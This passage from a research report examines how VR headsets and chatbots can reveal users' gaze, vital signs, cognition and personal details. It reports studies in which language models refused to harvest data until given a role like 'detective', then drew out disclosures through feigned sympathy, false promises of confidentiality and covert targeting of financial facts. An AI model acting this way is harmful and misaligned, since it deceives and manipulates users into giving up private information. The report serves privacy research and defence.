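Maynard and colleagues found that foveated rendering also reveals gaze indirectly, because drawing the sharp area around the point of gaze takes more work than drawing the rest. An app can add invisible drawing work at a known place in the scene and measure how long the headset takes to produce each image. If the wearer is looking at that place, the image takes slightly longer. By repeating this in different places, the app can estimate the direction of gaze without requesting eye-tracking data. It needs only the timing measurements that developers normally use to make games run smoothly.

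In a test of the attack, fifteen people wearing a Quest Pro looked freely around a virtual street for a minute. The average error was 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 degrees vertically. On a Varjo XR-4, a headset that runs from a PC, the errors were 4.0 and 3.2 degrees. Maynard and colleagues put the usual error of a headset's own eye tracker at two to three degrees. For an object two metres away, the Quest Pro errors amount to about 15 centimetres sideways and 10 up or down. That is accurate enough to tell which avatar or poster the wearer is looking at, but usually not which word.

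Individual estimates varied widely, with a horizontal standard deviation of 5.9 degrees. The method also gave only about one estimate a second, and people often move their eyes several times in that period, so it captures sustained attention but misses the fast movements that Lohr and colleagues used to recognise people. Maynard and colleagues did not try to infer anything about the participants from the estimates. Participants' ratings of picture quality and odd objects did not differ significantly between runs with and without the attack, though 15 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

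Permission prompts differ between headsets. The table is based on the comparison by Maynard and colleagues, who found that all four headsets let apps measure their own performance.

| Headset | Wearer must agree before an app uses foveated rendering | Gaze data that apps can request |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest Pro | Yes | Detailed |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Yes | Coarse or detailed |
| Varjo XR-4 | No | Detailed |
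| Apple Vision Pro | No | None |

On the Quest Pro and Galaxy XR, an app cannot use foveated rendering until the wearer agrees to it. Someone who agrees in order to get smoother graphics may also be giving the app a way to follow their eyes, even if it never requests gaze data. The Vision Pro shows no prompt because Apple protects gaze data by withholding it from apps altogether, so an attack that infers gaze from foveated rendering would matter most there. Researchers tested the attack on the Quest Pro and the Varjo, which supply the true gaze direction for comparison. Its success on the Vision Pro is inferred from how that headset works.

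Adding noise to the gaze data that apps request would not stop this attack, because the app never requests any. Weaker foveated rendering would help. When the researchers reduced its strength to a tenth for one participant, the horizontal error rose from 2.8 to 9.3 degrees. At that strength, however, the headset would lose much of the saving in processing power. Maynard and colleagues also built a simple detector that recognised the attack in one-second stretches of performance data with an F1 score of 0.99, but they warn that an attacker could vary the pattern to avoid detection.

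Motion sensors may give apps another way around the prompt. *When VR Meets BCI* (2026) used a headset's built-in motion sensors, which apps can read without restriction, to tell which of eight directions a person's eyes moved in, with 97.6% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same system recognised the 25 participants from their blinks with 98.4% accuracy. Eight directions are far less precise than a gaze point, and 25 people is a small group to tell apart. If the result holds in ordinary use, protecting this information would require headset makers to limit what apps can read from the motion sensors as well as the eye tracker, but apps need at least the position and rotation of the head to draw the scene.

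## Health and vital signs from headset sensors

A headset presses against the wearer's face, so its accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation, detect movements too small to see, including those caused by heartbeat and breathing. Several research teams have recovered vital signs this way. The evidence on memory loss and neurological disease comes mostly from clinical tests that patients take in a headset, and it is much harder to apply to people playing a game.

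### How a heartbeat moves the head

Each heartbeat pushes blood up into the aorta and the arteries of the neck, which makes the head move slightly in a circle. Floris, Solbiati and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Estimation by Inertial Sensors*, tested whether an Oculus Go headset could measure this movement. Their 30 healthy volunteers, aged 24 on average, rested for 30 seconds in each of three postures while an electrocardiogram (ECG) recorded their true heart rate.

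The gyroscope gave better results than the accelerometer. The software turned its readings into a heart rate in four steps.

1. It kept only vibrations of 10 to 13 cycles a second, which removed slower head movements.
2. It combined the three axes of rotation into one measure of how strong the vibration was at each moment.
3. It kept the rises and falls in strength that repeated 0.75 to 2.5 times a second, equivalent to 45 to 150 heartbeats a minute.
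4. It found the strongest repeating frequency and multiplied it by 60, so that a pattern repeating 1.2 times a second meant 72 beats a minute.

The signal can also have a strong component at twice the heart rate, which makes a resting rate of 60 beats per minute look like 120. The best version of the software therefore looked for a peak at half the frequency before accepting a high reading.

When the volunteers sat, the heart-rate estimates were 1.6 beats a minute too low on average, and about 95% of the errors were within 5.4 beats of that average. That margin grew to 11.6 beats when they stood and 19.4 when they lay down. In the breathing trials, the volunteers breathed in time with a recording, and the headset gave a usable signal in 98% of trials lying down, 60% sitting and 30% standing. Small body movements drowned out the breathing signal in the other trials.

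The method needs a still head, which is rare in a game. But Floris and colleagues point out that a game could make players hold still, for instance by requiring them to look at a fixed point before they reach the next level.

### Heart rate and breathing in use

In *FaceReader*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) tried to measure vital signs while people moved. They describe two further sources of vibration. Breathing widens and narrows the nasal passages and sinuses, which moves the tissue under the headset, and each pulse of blood moves the vessels of the face.

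The researchers first separated slow breathing movements from faster heartbeat movements. Other head and body movements often fall in the same frequency ranges, so a second filter kept only motion that repeated steadily. A neural network then reconstructed the breathing and pulse waves. The researchers had trained it on data from other people, who wore a breathing belt and an optical pulse sensor along with the headset. The table shows the reported errors for each device.

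| Headset | People | Sensor readings per second | Breathing error (breaths a minute) | Heart rate error (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest | 13 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| HTC Vive Pro Eye | 11 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 3.62 |
| Google Cardboard with a Samsung phone | 10 | 203 | 1.50 | 2.75 |

The heart rate errors are small enough to be useful. The breathing errors are less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues give 12 to 16 breaths a minute as the usual range, and if their participants were spread evenly across it, always guessing 14 would be off by only one breath a minute on average.

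The activities were also gentle. Participants sat or stood for a minute watching a video, browsed a web page with the controllers, and walked two metres. The walk took about three seconds, less time than one normal breath. The results therefore apply to someone watching a film or sitting in a virtual meeting, but provide little evidence about a player swinging their arms in Beat Saber.

The system also used heartbeats reconstructed from the same vibrations to recognise people. It picked the right person among 27 Quest users about 99% of the time when they switched apps or websites, and 95% of the time after a week. Schach and colleagues got only 18% to 31% across applications using body movement. The pool was small in both studies, but heartbeats have the advantage of not depending on the game a person is playing.

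The evidence that headsets can reveal body fat is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested ten people whose body fat ranged from 7.8% to 28.9%, and reported errors of 4.4 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the headset and the signal. If the ten were spread evenly over that range, guessing the middle value for everyone would give an average error of about 5.3 points.

### Blood pressure

*BPSniff* (Ye, Mahdad and colleagues, 2025) estimated blood pressure using the accelerometer of a Meta Quest. The 37 participants were university students aged 18 to 41, all with blood pressure that the researchers considered normal. Each wore the headset for five minutes while standing, sitting and lying down, with an ordinary blood pressure monitor for comparison. The software reconstructed the pulse wave from vibrations recorded by the accelerometer, measured features such as the time between peaks,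 and estimated blood pressure from how these changed from beat to beat. The researchers always tested it on someone whose data it had not trained on.

The average error was 1.75 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) for systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, and 1.34 mmHg for diastolic pressure, the lower one. The standard deviations were 5.76 and 4.22 mmHg. A common standard for blood pressure monitors allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg, so the system passed.

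The standard is a poor guide here, because the participants were so alike. Ye and colleagues also report how closely the estimates followed the true values (correlations of 0.86 and 0.82). For a standard deviation of errors *e* and a correlation *R*, the true values can have a standard deviation of at most:

e / √(1 − R²)

This gives about 11.3 mmHg for systolic pressure and 7.4 for diastolic pressure. Guessing the group's average diastolic pressure for everyone, without any headset data, would give errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of at most 7.4, so it would pass too. For systolic pressure, the system may have roughly halved the error of such a guess. That is a real signal, but the study did not select participants for high blood pressure, so it does not show that a headset can detect the condition.

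Movement made the blood pressure estimates worse. While participants played poker, pool and chess, which need little movement, the average systolic error rose to 5.81 mmHg and its standard deviation to 8.34 mmHg, both outside the standard.

The rate of sensor readings matters even more, because it limits who could use the method. At 100 readings a second, the standard deviation of the systolic error was 12.13 mmHg, and Ye and colleagues found that the system needed at least 350 a second to meet the standard. Games record telemetry at 60 to 144 readings a second, but an app on the headset could read the motion sensors at the higher rate without asking permission, as both research teams showed by building one. A character created by the app's developer could therefore use these readings, while a bot that joined a social platform as an ordinary user probably could not learn anyone's blood pressure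 from their avatar.

### Confusion, memory and neurological disease

Larger movements can indicate what a person is thinking. Wen and Miller (2025), in *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, recorded people making decisions in VR and had them mark the moments when they felt confused, hesitant or ready. Models given only head and hand movements recognised these states about as well as human observers did. These states pass quickly, and someone who hesitates for a few seconds may just be facing a hard choice.

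A model that infers a lasting decline in memory or attention has to separate it from many other reasons for moving slowly. Munoz and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Development of Classifiers to Determine Factors Associated With Older Adult's Cognitive Functions*, using head movements from older adults who played VR exercise games. The study had 13 participants, so even a model that fitted all of them well could reflect the habits of a few individuals.

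Clinical studies have tested more people, but on tasks the researchers chose. *Comparison of Gaze Behavior During a Visual Search Task* (Inoue, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 people with Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy people, all aged 65 or older, as they searched the drinks section of a virtual supermarket in a headset with eye tracking. Finding an item on a shelf requires spatial attention, which declines in Alzheimer's disease. *Possibility of screening for mild cognitive impairment* (Kodama, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 143 patients in a headset on memory, judgement, spatial ability, calculation and language. Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in thinking or memory that leaves a person able to live independently. The researchers wanted a quicker alternative to a standard paper test that takes a trained examiner about 15 minutes.

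According to *Advances in ocular motor and pupil biomarkers for neurological disorders* (2026), a headset suits such tests because it can show every patient the same moving target in the same conditions and block out distractions. The tests' accuracy is less settled. *Validity, diagnostic accuracy, and feasibility of trail making test in virtual reality* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which VR screening for cognitive impairment had high sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. But the results varied widely between studies, which used different tasks and ways of choosing patients. Also, few VR tests have normative data, the typical scores for healthy people that a doctor needs to tell whether a patient's score is unusual.

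### Screening 100,000 players

Suppose that a developer obtained a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for some condition, and ran it on movement recordings from a game. BeatLeader alone holds recordings from more than 100,000 players, according to Ibragimov and Ragan. If 2% of them had the condition, the share of flagged players who really had it would be:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

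Among 100,000 players, the test would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 who had the condition and 9,800 of the 98,000 who did not. The table shows how the share of flagged players who have the condition changes with how common it is.

| Share of the group with the condition | Correctly flagged, per 100,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 100,000 | Flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
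| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The top row resembles a clinical study with groups of similar size, such as the supermarket experiment. Screening the mostly young players of a rhythm game for dementia would be closer to the bottom row. An observer could improve the odds by testing only older players, since dementia is more common among them. Recording everyone for longer would help less, because a model's mistakes about one person tend to recur across that person's recordings.

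The calculation is also generous in assuming that the test stays 90% accurate outside the clinic. Researchers who compare patients with healthy volunteers often leave out the people who are hardest to classify. A player base includes people who are tired, drunk, depressed or recovering from an injury, and some of them will move like patients. If sensitivity fell to 70% and specificity to 80% among players, and 2% of them had the condition, only about 7% of those flagged would have it.

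The tasks also differ. Delgado and Moon (2025), in *Head-Mounted Display Virtual Reality for Cognitive and Physical Function in Older Adults*, reviewed 12 studies with 809 participants and found that researchers had built 28 of the 32 applications themselves. A model trained on how patients search a virtual shelf may not work on data from a commercial game. VR scores also depend on physical ability, motivation and familiarity with the technology, according to *Multimodal Sensing and Digital Biomarkers in Virtual Reality-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation* (2026). Long pauses and repeated corrections may indicate poor planning, but a 75-year-old who has never held a controller may show both for that reason alone.

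No large study has tested for illness among ordinary players. The closest is the survey of Beat Saber players by Nair and colleagues, in which predictions of disability were only slightly better than chance.

### What a wrong guess can do

A false positive does limited damage in a clinic, because the doctor orders a better test to check it. A company that scores its users has little reason to check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medical insurers could charge people different prices based on vital signs from their headsets, and Ye and colleagues add that employers could discriminate against people with heart conditions. Neither team found a company doing this. An insurer could profit from a test that is wrong about most of the people it flags, if those people cost slightly more to insure on average than everyone else. Most of the people charged the higher price would then be healthy.

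A player whom a game wrongly labels as forgetful might never find out, and so could not correct the label. A patient whom a doctor misdiagnoses can at least ask for a second opinion. The label could also bring the player advertisements for memory supplements or attract fraudsters who look for confused people. An accurate guess reveals a condition that the person may have chosen to keep private, and the laws that protect health records may not cover a guess by a game company.

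### The same signals in care

In June 2023, five months before FaceReader appeared at a security conference, several of the same researchers presented the method as a medical tool. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Passive Vital Sign Monitoring via Facial Vibrations Leveraging AR/VR Headsets* that doctors could follow a patient's breathing and pulse during a remote appointment without sending sensors to the patient's home. They also suggested that teachers could use the signals to find inactive students in a virtual classroom, which many students might consider surveillance.

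Headsets can also add detail to existing tests of movement. In the Timed Up-and-Go test, a patient stands up from a chair, walks, turns and sits down again. A clinician usually records only the total time with a stopwatch. *Validation of a Virtual Reality-Based Timed Up-and-Go Test Using Body-Worn Motion Trackers* (2026) describes a version with a headset and body trackers that times each part separately, which can distinguish a slow turn from a slow rise from the chair.

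Rehabilitation programs use movement data to adjust exercises as the patient works. *Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026) describes an augmented reality system that draws a path in the air for a patient's limb to follow and significantly improved the precision of patients' movements. It also cites reviews in which children and adolescents with autism became more socially engaged and less anxious after therapy with XR or remote care. These treatment results do not show that a headset can recognise autism.

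*Neurotechnological Approaches to Cognitive Rehabilitation in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2025) describes a 2020 trial by Thapa and colleagues with 68 patients aged 55 to 85 who had mild cognitive impairment. Half played four VR games, three times a week for eight weeks, and their cognitive function improved. The other half attended eight classes on general health. The players trained for 40 hours, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra activity and company.

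## Games and chatbots built to draw out personal details

A Beat Saber recording shows only the movements the game prompts. An observer who wants to know a player's wingspan needs a moment when both arms are fully stretched, which may never happen. A developer who controls the game can write a puzzle that requires that pose. Elicitation means getting a person to reveal information, either by arranging a situation that makes them show it or by asking.

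Disguising data collection as entertainment is older than consumer VR. In *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022) note that the British political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica held data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of it from quizzes that looked like entertaining personality tests. People trying to do well at a challenge think less about what their answers reveal. Nair and colleagues built a VR game on this principle, and another team later tested chatbots instructed to obtain personal details in conversation.

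### An escape room that measures its players

The game, MetaData, takes place in a virtual office. In each room the player solves a puzzle, says a password aloud and moves on. Most of the 24 puzzles measured something about the player, while five rooms collected little or nothing and served as camouflage. Sessions lasted about 10 to 20 minutes. The first version of the study had 30 participants, according to SoS-VO's summary, *Study Outlines Privacy Risks in Metaverse Virtual Worlds*. The final version, which Nair and colleagues published in 2023, had 50.

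One wall shows four stick figures in different poses, and copying each pose uncovers a letter of the password. One figure holds both arms straight out to the sides, so when the player copies it, the distance between the controllers gives the player's wingspan. In another room the player copies a series of squats, and the drop in the headset's height shows how deep each squat is. The researchers treated a squat of less than a quarter of the player's height as a sign of low fitness.

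The colour puzzle shows letters on plates of coloured dots, the kind used in eye tests. A player with ordinary colour vision reads "daisy", while a player with red-green colour blindness reads "as". Either word opens the door, so neither player has reason to suspect a test.

In the language puzzle, the word "apple" appears in eight languages, including Hindi, Mandarin and Arabic. Players look towards a version they can read as they say the answer. The study did not use eye tracking, so head direction must have been enough to show which version they were looking towards.

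Other rooms contain disguised parts of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test doctors use to screen for problems with memory and thinking. The player has to recall passwords from earlier rooms, count down from 100 in sevens, name animals and pick out today's date.

### How accurate the game was

After the game, the researchers compared its results with tape measurements, a paper version of the cognitive test and the participants' own answers. The table shows the main attributes.

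| Attribute | What the estimate used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Headset position | Within 5 cm for 76% of people, within 7 cm for 94% |
| Wingspan | Controller positions during the pose | Within 7 cm for 78%, within 12 cm for 98% |
| Handedness | Hand movements and button presses | 96% correct |
| Red-green colour blindness | Password spoken | 100% correct |
| Short sight, long sight | Reading distant or small text | 80% and 72% correct |
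| Reaction time above or below 250 milliseconds | Button press after a signal | 88% correct |
| Low physical fitness | Depth of squats | 86% correct |
| A language other than English | Direction faced while answering | 90% correct among multilingual people |
| Cognitive test score | Answers to several puzzles | Within 2 points for 94% |
| Location | Delay of signals to several servers | Within 500 km for 94% |
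| Gender | Voice, height, wingspan, distance between the eyes | 98% correct |
| Ethnicity | Voice, language, height | 98% correct |
| Age | Near vision, reaction time, height, time taken, cognitive score | Within 1.5 years for 100% |
| Disability | Eyesight, fitness, cognitive score | 100% correct |

None of the attributes required a camera to infer. The microphone was most useful for inferring gender and ethnicity. From voice alone, software identified gender correctly 98% of the time, but ethnicity only 66% of the time. Fellow players have no access to the network measurements, but they could use the delay in someone's speech as a rough clue to their location.

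The game also depended on speech because players answered the colour, memory and language puzzles aloud. The researchers themselves listened to the passwords, pressed a key to move the player to the next room and noted some results by hand. Nair and colleagues say that a finished game could automate these steps. Their experiment shows what a human listener can learn from the puzzles. A fully automatic version would also depend on speech recognition.

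The researchers' claim of "over 25" attributes includes more than personal traits. Of the 29 they list, six describe the headset or computer, three the size of the room and one the player's location. Estimates of each arm's length failed almost completely because the headset and controllers give no reliable centre point to measure from. The game still identified the longer arm for the six people whose arms differed by at least three centimetres.

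The body measurements are believable. For height, the reported R² of 0.75 means the errors were about half as large as those from always guessing the group's average, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The game identified handedness with 96% accuracy, but 94% of the participants were right-handed, so always guessing "right" would have scored only two points lower. The eyesight result relied on players taking off their glasses or contact lenses when the researchers asked. A real game could not enforce that, though it could still find players who need glasses and aren't wearing them.

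The cognitive result shows that a game can disguise a known test. Each participant also took the paper version, half before the game and half after, so the two scores should agree closely if the disguise doesn't make the questions harder. College students were overrepresented among the participants, so the study provides little evidence on whether such a game could detect dementia in older players.

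The perfect score for disability is almost meaningless. One participant reported a physical disability and three a mental one, so always answering "none" would have been right about 92% of the time. The researchers kept the people they tested out of the training data, so when they tested the only participant with a physical disability, that data contained no examples of one. The model's correct answer for that person cannot show that it had learned to recognise such conditions.

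The age result is also hard to accept. Reaction times and eyesight vary a lot among people born in the same year, yet the model placed everyone within 18 months. The researchers used software that tries many kinds of model and combinations of inputs and keeps the best. With only 50 people, repeated random splits into training and test groups would reuse the same people. If the software chose its inputs using data from people it was later tested on, the scores would be too high. Tricomi and colleagues' models, which used head movement, could not even tell people in their early twenties from people in their late twenties.

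MetaData's abstract calls the data collection covert, but participants knew that the game would collect personal data and which broad categories it would cover. They did not know the exact attributes until the end, and none could correctly name more than three. This is good evidence that players don't recognise such puzzles as measurements, even when they have reason to be suspicious.

### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

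A chatbot can obtain facts that people would not reveal through their poses or by solving puzzles. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared chatbots instructed to collect personal details with ordinary ones. The trial assigned people to chatbots at random, so differences between the groups probably come from the chatbots and not from the people.

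The researchers wrote four sets of instructions:

- **Ordinary:** the chatbot simply holds a conversation.
- **Direct:** it openly asks for personal information at every turn.
- **User-benefit:** it first answers the person's request and then asks.
- **Reciprocal:** it answers the request, responds with sympathy, tells short stories about other people's similar experiences, promises confidentiality and asks.

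They combined each set with three language models: Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This produced 12 chatbots, each tested with 40 to 45 people. The models refused when simply told to collect personal data, but complied when assigned a role such as "detective". King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) stresses that people without much programming knowledge could make similar changes.

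The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave them $4 for about 20 minutes. Participants could talk about anything, though the page listed some opening questions they could use. The researchers told them only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and afterwards explained its real purpose and let anyone withdraw their data.

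To count what people disclosed, the researchers used a language model to extract 103 kinds of personal information from the conversations. One researcher checked 60 conversations by hand, and their labels agreed well with the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers consider the counts suitable for comparing the chatbots, but not exact totals.

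### What people disclosed

| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | How people saw it | Confirmed false details, out of 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Low risk, trusted | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | High risk, least trusted | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | High risk | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct and user-benefit, far more than ordinary | Lowest risk of the three collecting chatbots, trusted like the ordinary one | 4 |

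People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health conditions and income came up less often. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most, since people often trade privacy for something useful, but it collected no more than the direct one. The direct chatbots offered help before asking questions in 54% of their conversations, although their instructions did not call for it, so the two behaved alike.

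King's College London says people revealed "up to 12.5 times more" information to the chatbots built to draw out personal details than to ordinary ones. The ordinary chatbots collected close to nothing, so the ratio can be large even if the extra amount is modest. They rarely asked for personal details in 85% of their conversations, so much of the difference comes simply from asking. The trial had no harmless chatbot that asked questions for a good reason, as a medical booking system would, so it can't show how much of the effect requires bad intent.

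To see whether the conversation itself mattered, the researchers gave 50 other people an optional form before a promised chat. Only 12 (24%) entered any personal details. With the larger Llama model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. The comparison favours the chatbots, because the researchers picked the two that had collected the most and the form was clearly marked as optional. But those differences can't easily explain a gap between 24% and more than 90%.

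People also gave the chatbots a different kind of answer. The three people who wrote something in the form's open field mentioned country music, travel, and family and reading. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice. When it asked how the couple met, the participant said that they had met at 16 and would marry in August, and that the participant's mother was still against it. A form's designer would have had to anticipate that story to ask for it.

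### Truthful answers and paid participants

Getting people to disclose more details does not necessarily produce more accurate information. Some people openly told the direct and user-benefit chatbots that a name was fictitious, and others gave an age range or "a small city". The researchers checked what they could against the participants' Prolific profiles. Of 70 people who admitted giving false data, 41 had disclosed something checkable, and 40 of those had given false details. Of 70 people who said they had been truthful, 20 had disclosed something checkable, and 17 of those had given details that matched their profiles.

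Of the 40 confirmed cases, 33 involved the direct or user-benefit chatbots. Zhan and colleagues therefore call the reciprocal approach the most effective, although it collected fewer details. They did not count the true details that each chatbot obtained, so the direct chatbot could have collected more true details than the reciprocal one, along with more false ones. The false details would matter to a fraudster who needs a correct date of birth, but an advertiser could probably tolerate them.

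Payment may have inflated the results for the more intrusive chatbots. People felt uncomfortable in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One participant said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Outside a study, many of these people would have closed the window, but they had a paid task to finish. The participants also answer questionnaires regularly, which may make them more willing to give their age or job. Payment should have inflated the reciprocal chatbot's results less, because its users reported no discomfort with the questions.

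The larger Llama model obtained more details than the two smaller models. Mistral often stopped asking questions after two or three exchanges and only answered the user's. The larger Llama asked several questions at once. People noticed this, but they did not rate the model as riskier. All three models are much weaker than those of 2026, and a model that follows instructions better would probably keep asking for longer and time its questions better. The trial covered a single session, so it doesn't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot for months.

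### Sympathy, self-disclosure and choosing an approach

The reciprocal chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial combined several techniques, so the trial can't separate their effects. Participants praised the chatbot's sympathy and relevant questions. A few disliked its stories about other people's experiences, which they found inauthentic, and one told it, "You're just an AI".

Other research is also divided on whether people disclose more to a system that talks about itself. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) summarises research showing that people share more with conversational systems that seem to reciprocate and talk about themselves, and that a voice or a visible face can strengthen trust further. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), however, people who worked on a task with a robot that talked a lot about itself disclosed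 less overall than those whose robot said little. A prompt from the robot clearly helped, multiplying the odds of a more personal reply by about five (e^1.60 ≈ 5). Prompts had a stronger effect with the talkative robot, which suggests that its talk mainly reduced what people volunteered and had little effect on their answers.

A chatbot can also change its approach during the conversation. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested one that repeatedly estimated how willing and able the person was to share information and chose its next move accordingly. It secretly sought a particular kind of fact, such as financial details, rather than whatever the person happened to mention. It succeeded in most conversations, far more often than a chatbot with the same aim but no such strategies, and people trusted the two about equally.

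Everyday habits came up in nearly every conversation that targeted them and in more than three quarters of those that didn't. Login details and similar secrets were much harder to get, and came up in fewer than half of the conversations that targeted them. One participant refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it. A fixed rule like this seems to protect people better than judging each request as it comes.

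The evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues divided the 84 participants among seven versions of the chatbot and two types of aim, leaving about six people for each combination. Each person had nine conversations, but like repeated Beat Saber recordings of one player, these are not independent. Most participants were Chinese university students, and the researchers did not check participants' answers against their real personal details.

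### What choosing the stimulus adds

Neither experiment directly measured the advantage of acting over watching. MetaData had no group that played an ordinary game, and the chatbot trial recorded no movement. A rough comparison with the Beat Saber attribute study is possible if accuracy is converted into bits. For a yes-or-no trait that half the people have, and a model that is equally accurate on both answers, a guess with accuracy *a* provides:

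information = 1 + a × log₂(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a) bits

Guessing gives 0 bits and certainty gives 1. The last row of the table is calculated as if the 57 ages from 19 to 75, the range in the chatbot trial, were equally common, which gives log₂(57) ≈ 5.8 bits.

| Trait and method | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Colour blindness, from Beat Saber movement | 52% | 0.00 bits |
| Colour blindness, from the escape-room puzzle | 100% | 1 bit |
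| Sex or gender, from Beat Saber movement | 63% | 0.05 bits |
| Gender, from the voice in the escape room | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| Older or younger, from Beat Saber movement | 78% | 0.24 bits |
| Exact age, from a truthful answer | 100% | 5.8 bits |

The colour-blindness rows are the strongest evidence for elicitation. The Beat Saber model did no better than chance, probably because the game seldom requires players to tell red from green. The escape room included a puzzle that colour-blind players had to answer differently. The 100% figure is uncertain, since the 50 participants probably included only a few with the condition, but the puzzle is based on an established medical test. For gender, most of the gain came from adding a microphone, and the game contributed by making everyone speak.

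Designers can also collect personal details faster because they control the game or conversation. The Beat Saber predictions used 12 to 28 minutes of movement per person. MetaData's 24 rooms took 10 to 20 minutes, or 25 to 50 seconds each on average. A chatbot may need only one question to learn someone's age. The time saved is therefore large for facts that people know and will state, and for abilities that a short test can reveal. It would be smaller for traits that have no short test or that people tend to hide.

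A game measures players' bodies and abilities, including some abilities they have never measured themselves, such as reaction time. Players who don't know what a puzzle measures will find it difficult to fake a result. A squat can show that someone is unfit, but not whether the cause is an injury, a pregnancy or a desk job. A chatbot can ask about the cause, but because the person knows what is being asked, they can refuse to answer or lie, as many did when the questions seemed unrelated to what they had asked for.

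## How much more an agent that talks and tracks could learn

An embodied AI agent in a headset could detect that the wearer's squat was shallow and also ask what caused it. No published experiment appears to have measured how much more an agent can infer by combining conversation with tracking data. To measure this, researchers could run the same agent with and without headset telemetry or gaze data and compare its inferences about people whose traits they already knew. A few studies have recorded conversation and body signals together for other purposes, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

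### Studies that recorded both

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalityScanner*, came closest. They recorded 150 people in VR headsets acting out their first day at a new company. Each person rode a lift with strangers, tidied a desk and gave a welcome speech. Participants could also talk freely with characters run by AI models. The researchers collected ten kinds of data, including speech, gaze, facial movement and body pose, and trained a Transformer to predict scores for five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

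The design makes any accuracy figure hard to interpret. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, but three psychologists then watched them during the tasks and corrected answers they disagreed with. The "true" scores therefore partly describe the behaviour that the model analysed. The researchers also cut the sessions into 27,000 ten-second clips and report splitting these clips into training and test sets. Clips of the same person may therefore be in both sets, which would inflate the accuracy. Even a split by person would have left only about 30 people for testing.

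*A virtual reality-based multimodal framework for adolescent depression screening using machine learning* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 115 adolescents, 51 of them with diagnosed depression. Each spent ten minutes in a virtual forest, talking about their worries and hopes with a character that ran on Claude, Anthropic's LLM, while instruments recorded their brain waves, eye movements and heartbeat. A model trained on these signals classified 81.7% of the participants correctly, whereas labelling everyone healthy would have been correct for 56%. It recognised about 61 of the 64 healthy adolescents but only about 33 of the 51 with depression.

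The researchers recorded what the participants said but left it out of the model, so the study cannot show what the words would have added. The signals may also have reflected age, since the adolescents with depression were two years older on average. The virtual forest ran on computers, apparently without a headset.

Two smaller studies also had people talk to avatars. Takemoto, Aispuriete and colleagues (2023), in *Depression detection using virtual avatar communication and eye tracking*, found differences in eye movements between 12 people with symptoms of depression and 15 without. *Differentiating depression using facial expressions in a virtual avatar communication system* also measured speech, facial expression and heart rate, but its participants talked to the avatar through a monitor.

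Privacy researchers have mostly left out speech. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 30 of the 62 attack papers in their review test at least two kinds of movement data, usually head and hands. Speech is not among the review's five categories. The escape-room game combined speech with movement, but its players spoke passwords rather than holding a conversation.

### What an answer adds to a movement

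Many facts do not show up in movement data, such as whom a person lives with or why they gave up driving. The chatbot trial showed that many people will give personal details when a chatbot asks. A model can also infer facts that nobody stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that request alone, a model could infer the person's role at work, their relationship with their manager and something about their health.

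The researchers built a tool that drew such conclusions using only the text of 18 regular users' ChatGPT histories, then showed each user their own results. The participants rated 166 of 215 conclusions (77%) as accurate. The 215 were not a random sample, because participants chose half for standing out and the tool chose the other half for being sensitive.

The value of adding a movement cue to such evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among people with a trait than among people without it. Each new cue multiplies the odds:

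odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that 10% of an agent's users have some health condition, so the odds that a given user has it are 1 to 9. Slow movement appears in 60% of people with the condition and 40% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Among people with the condition, 30% mention tiring easily, compared with 5% of the others, a ratio of 6.

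| What the agent has observed | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
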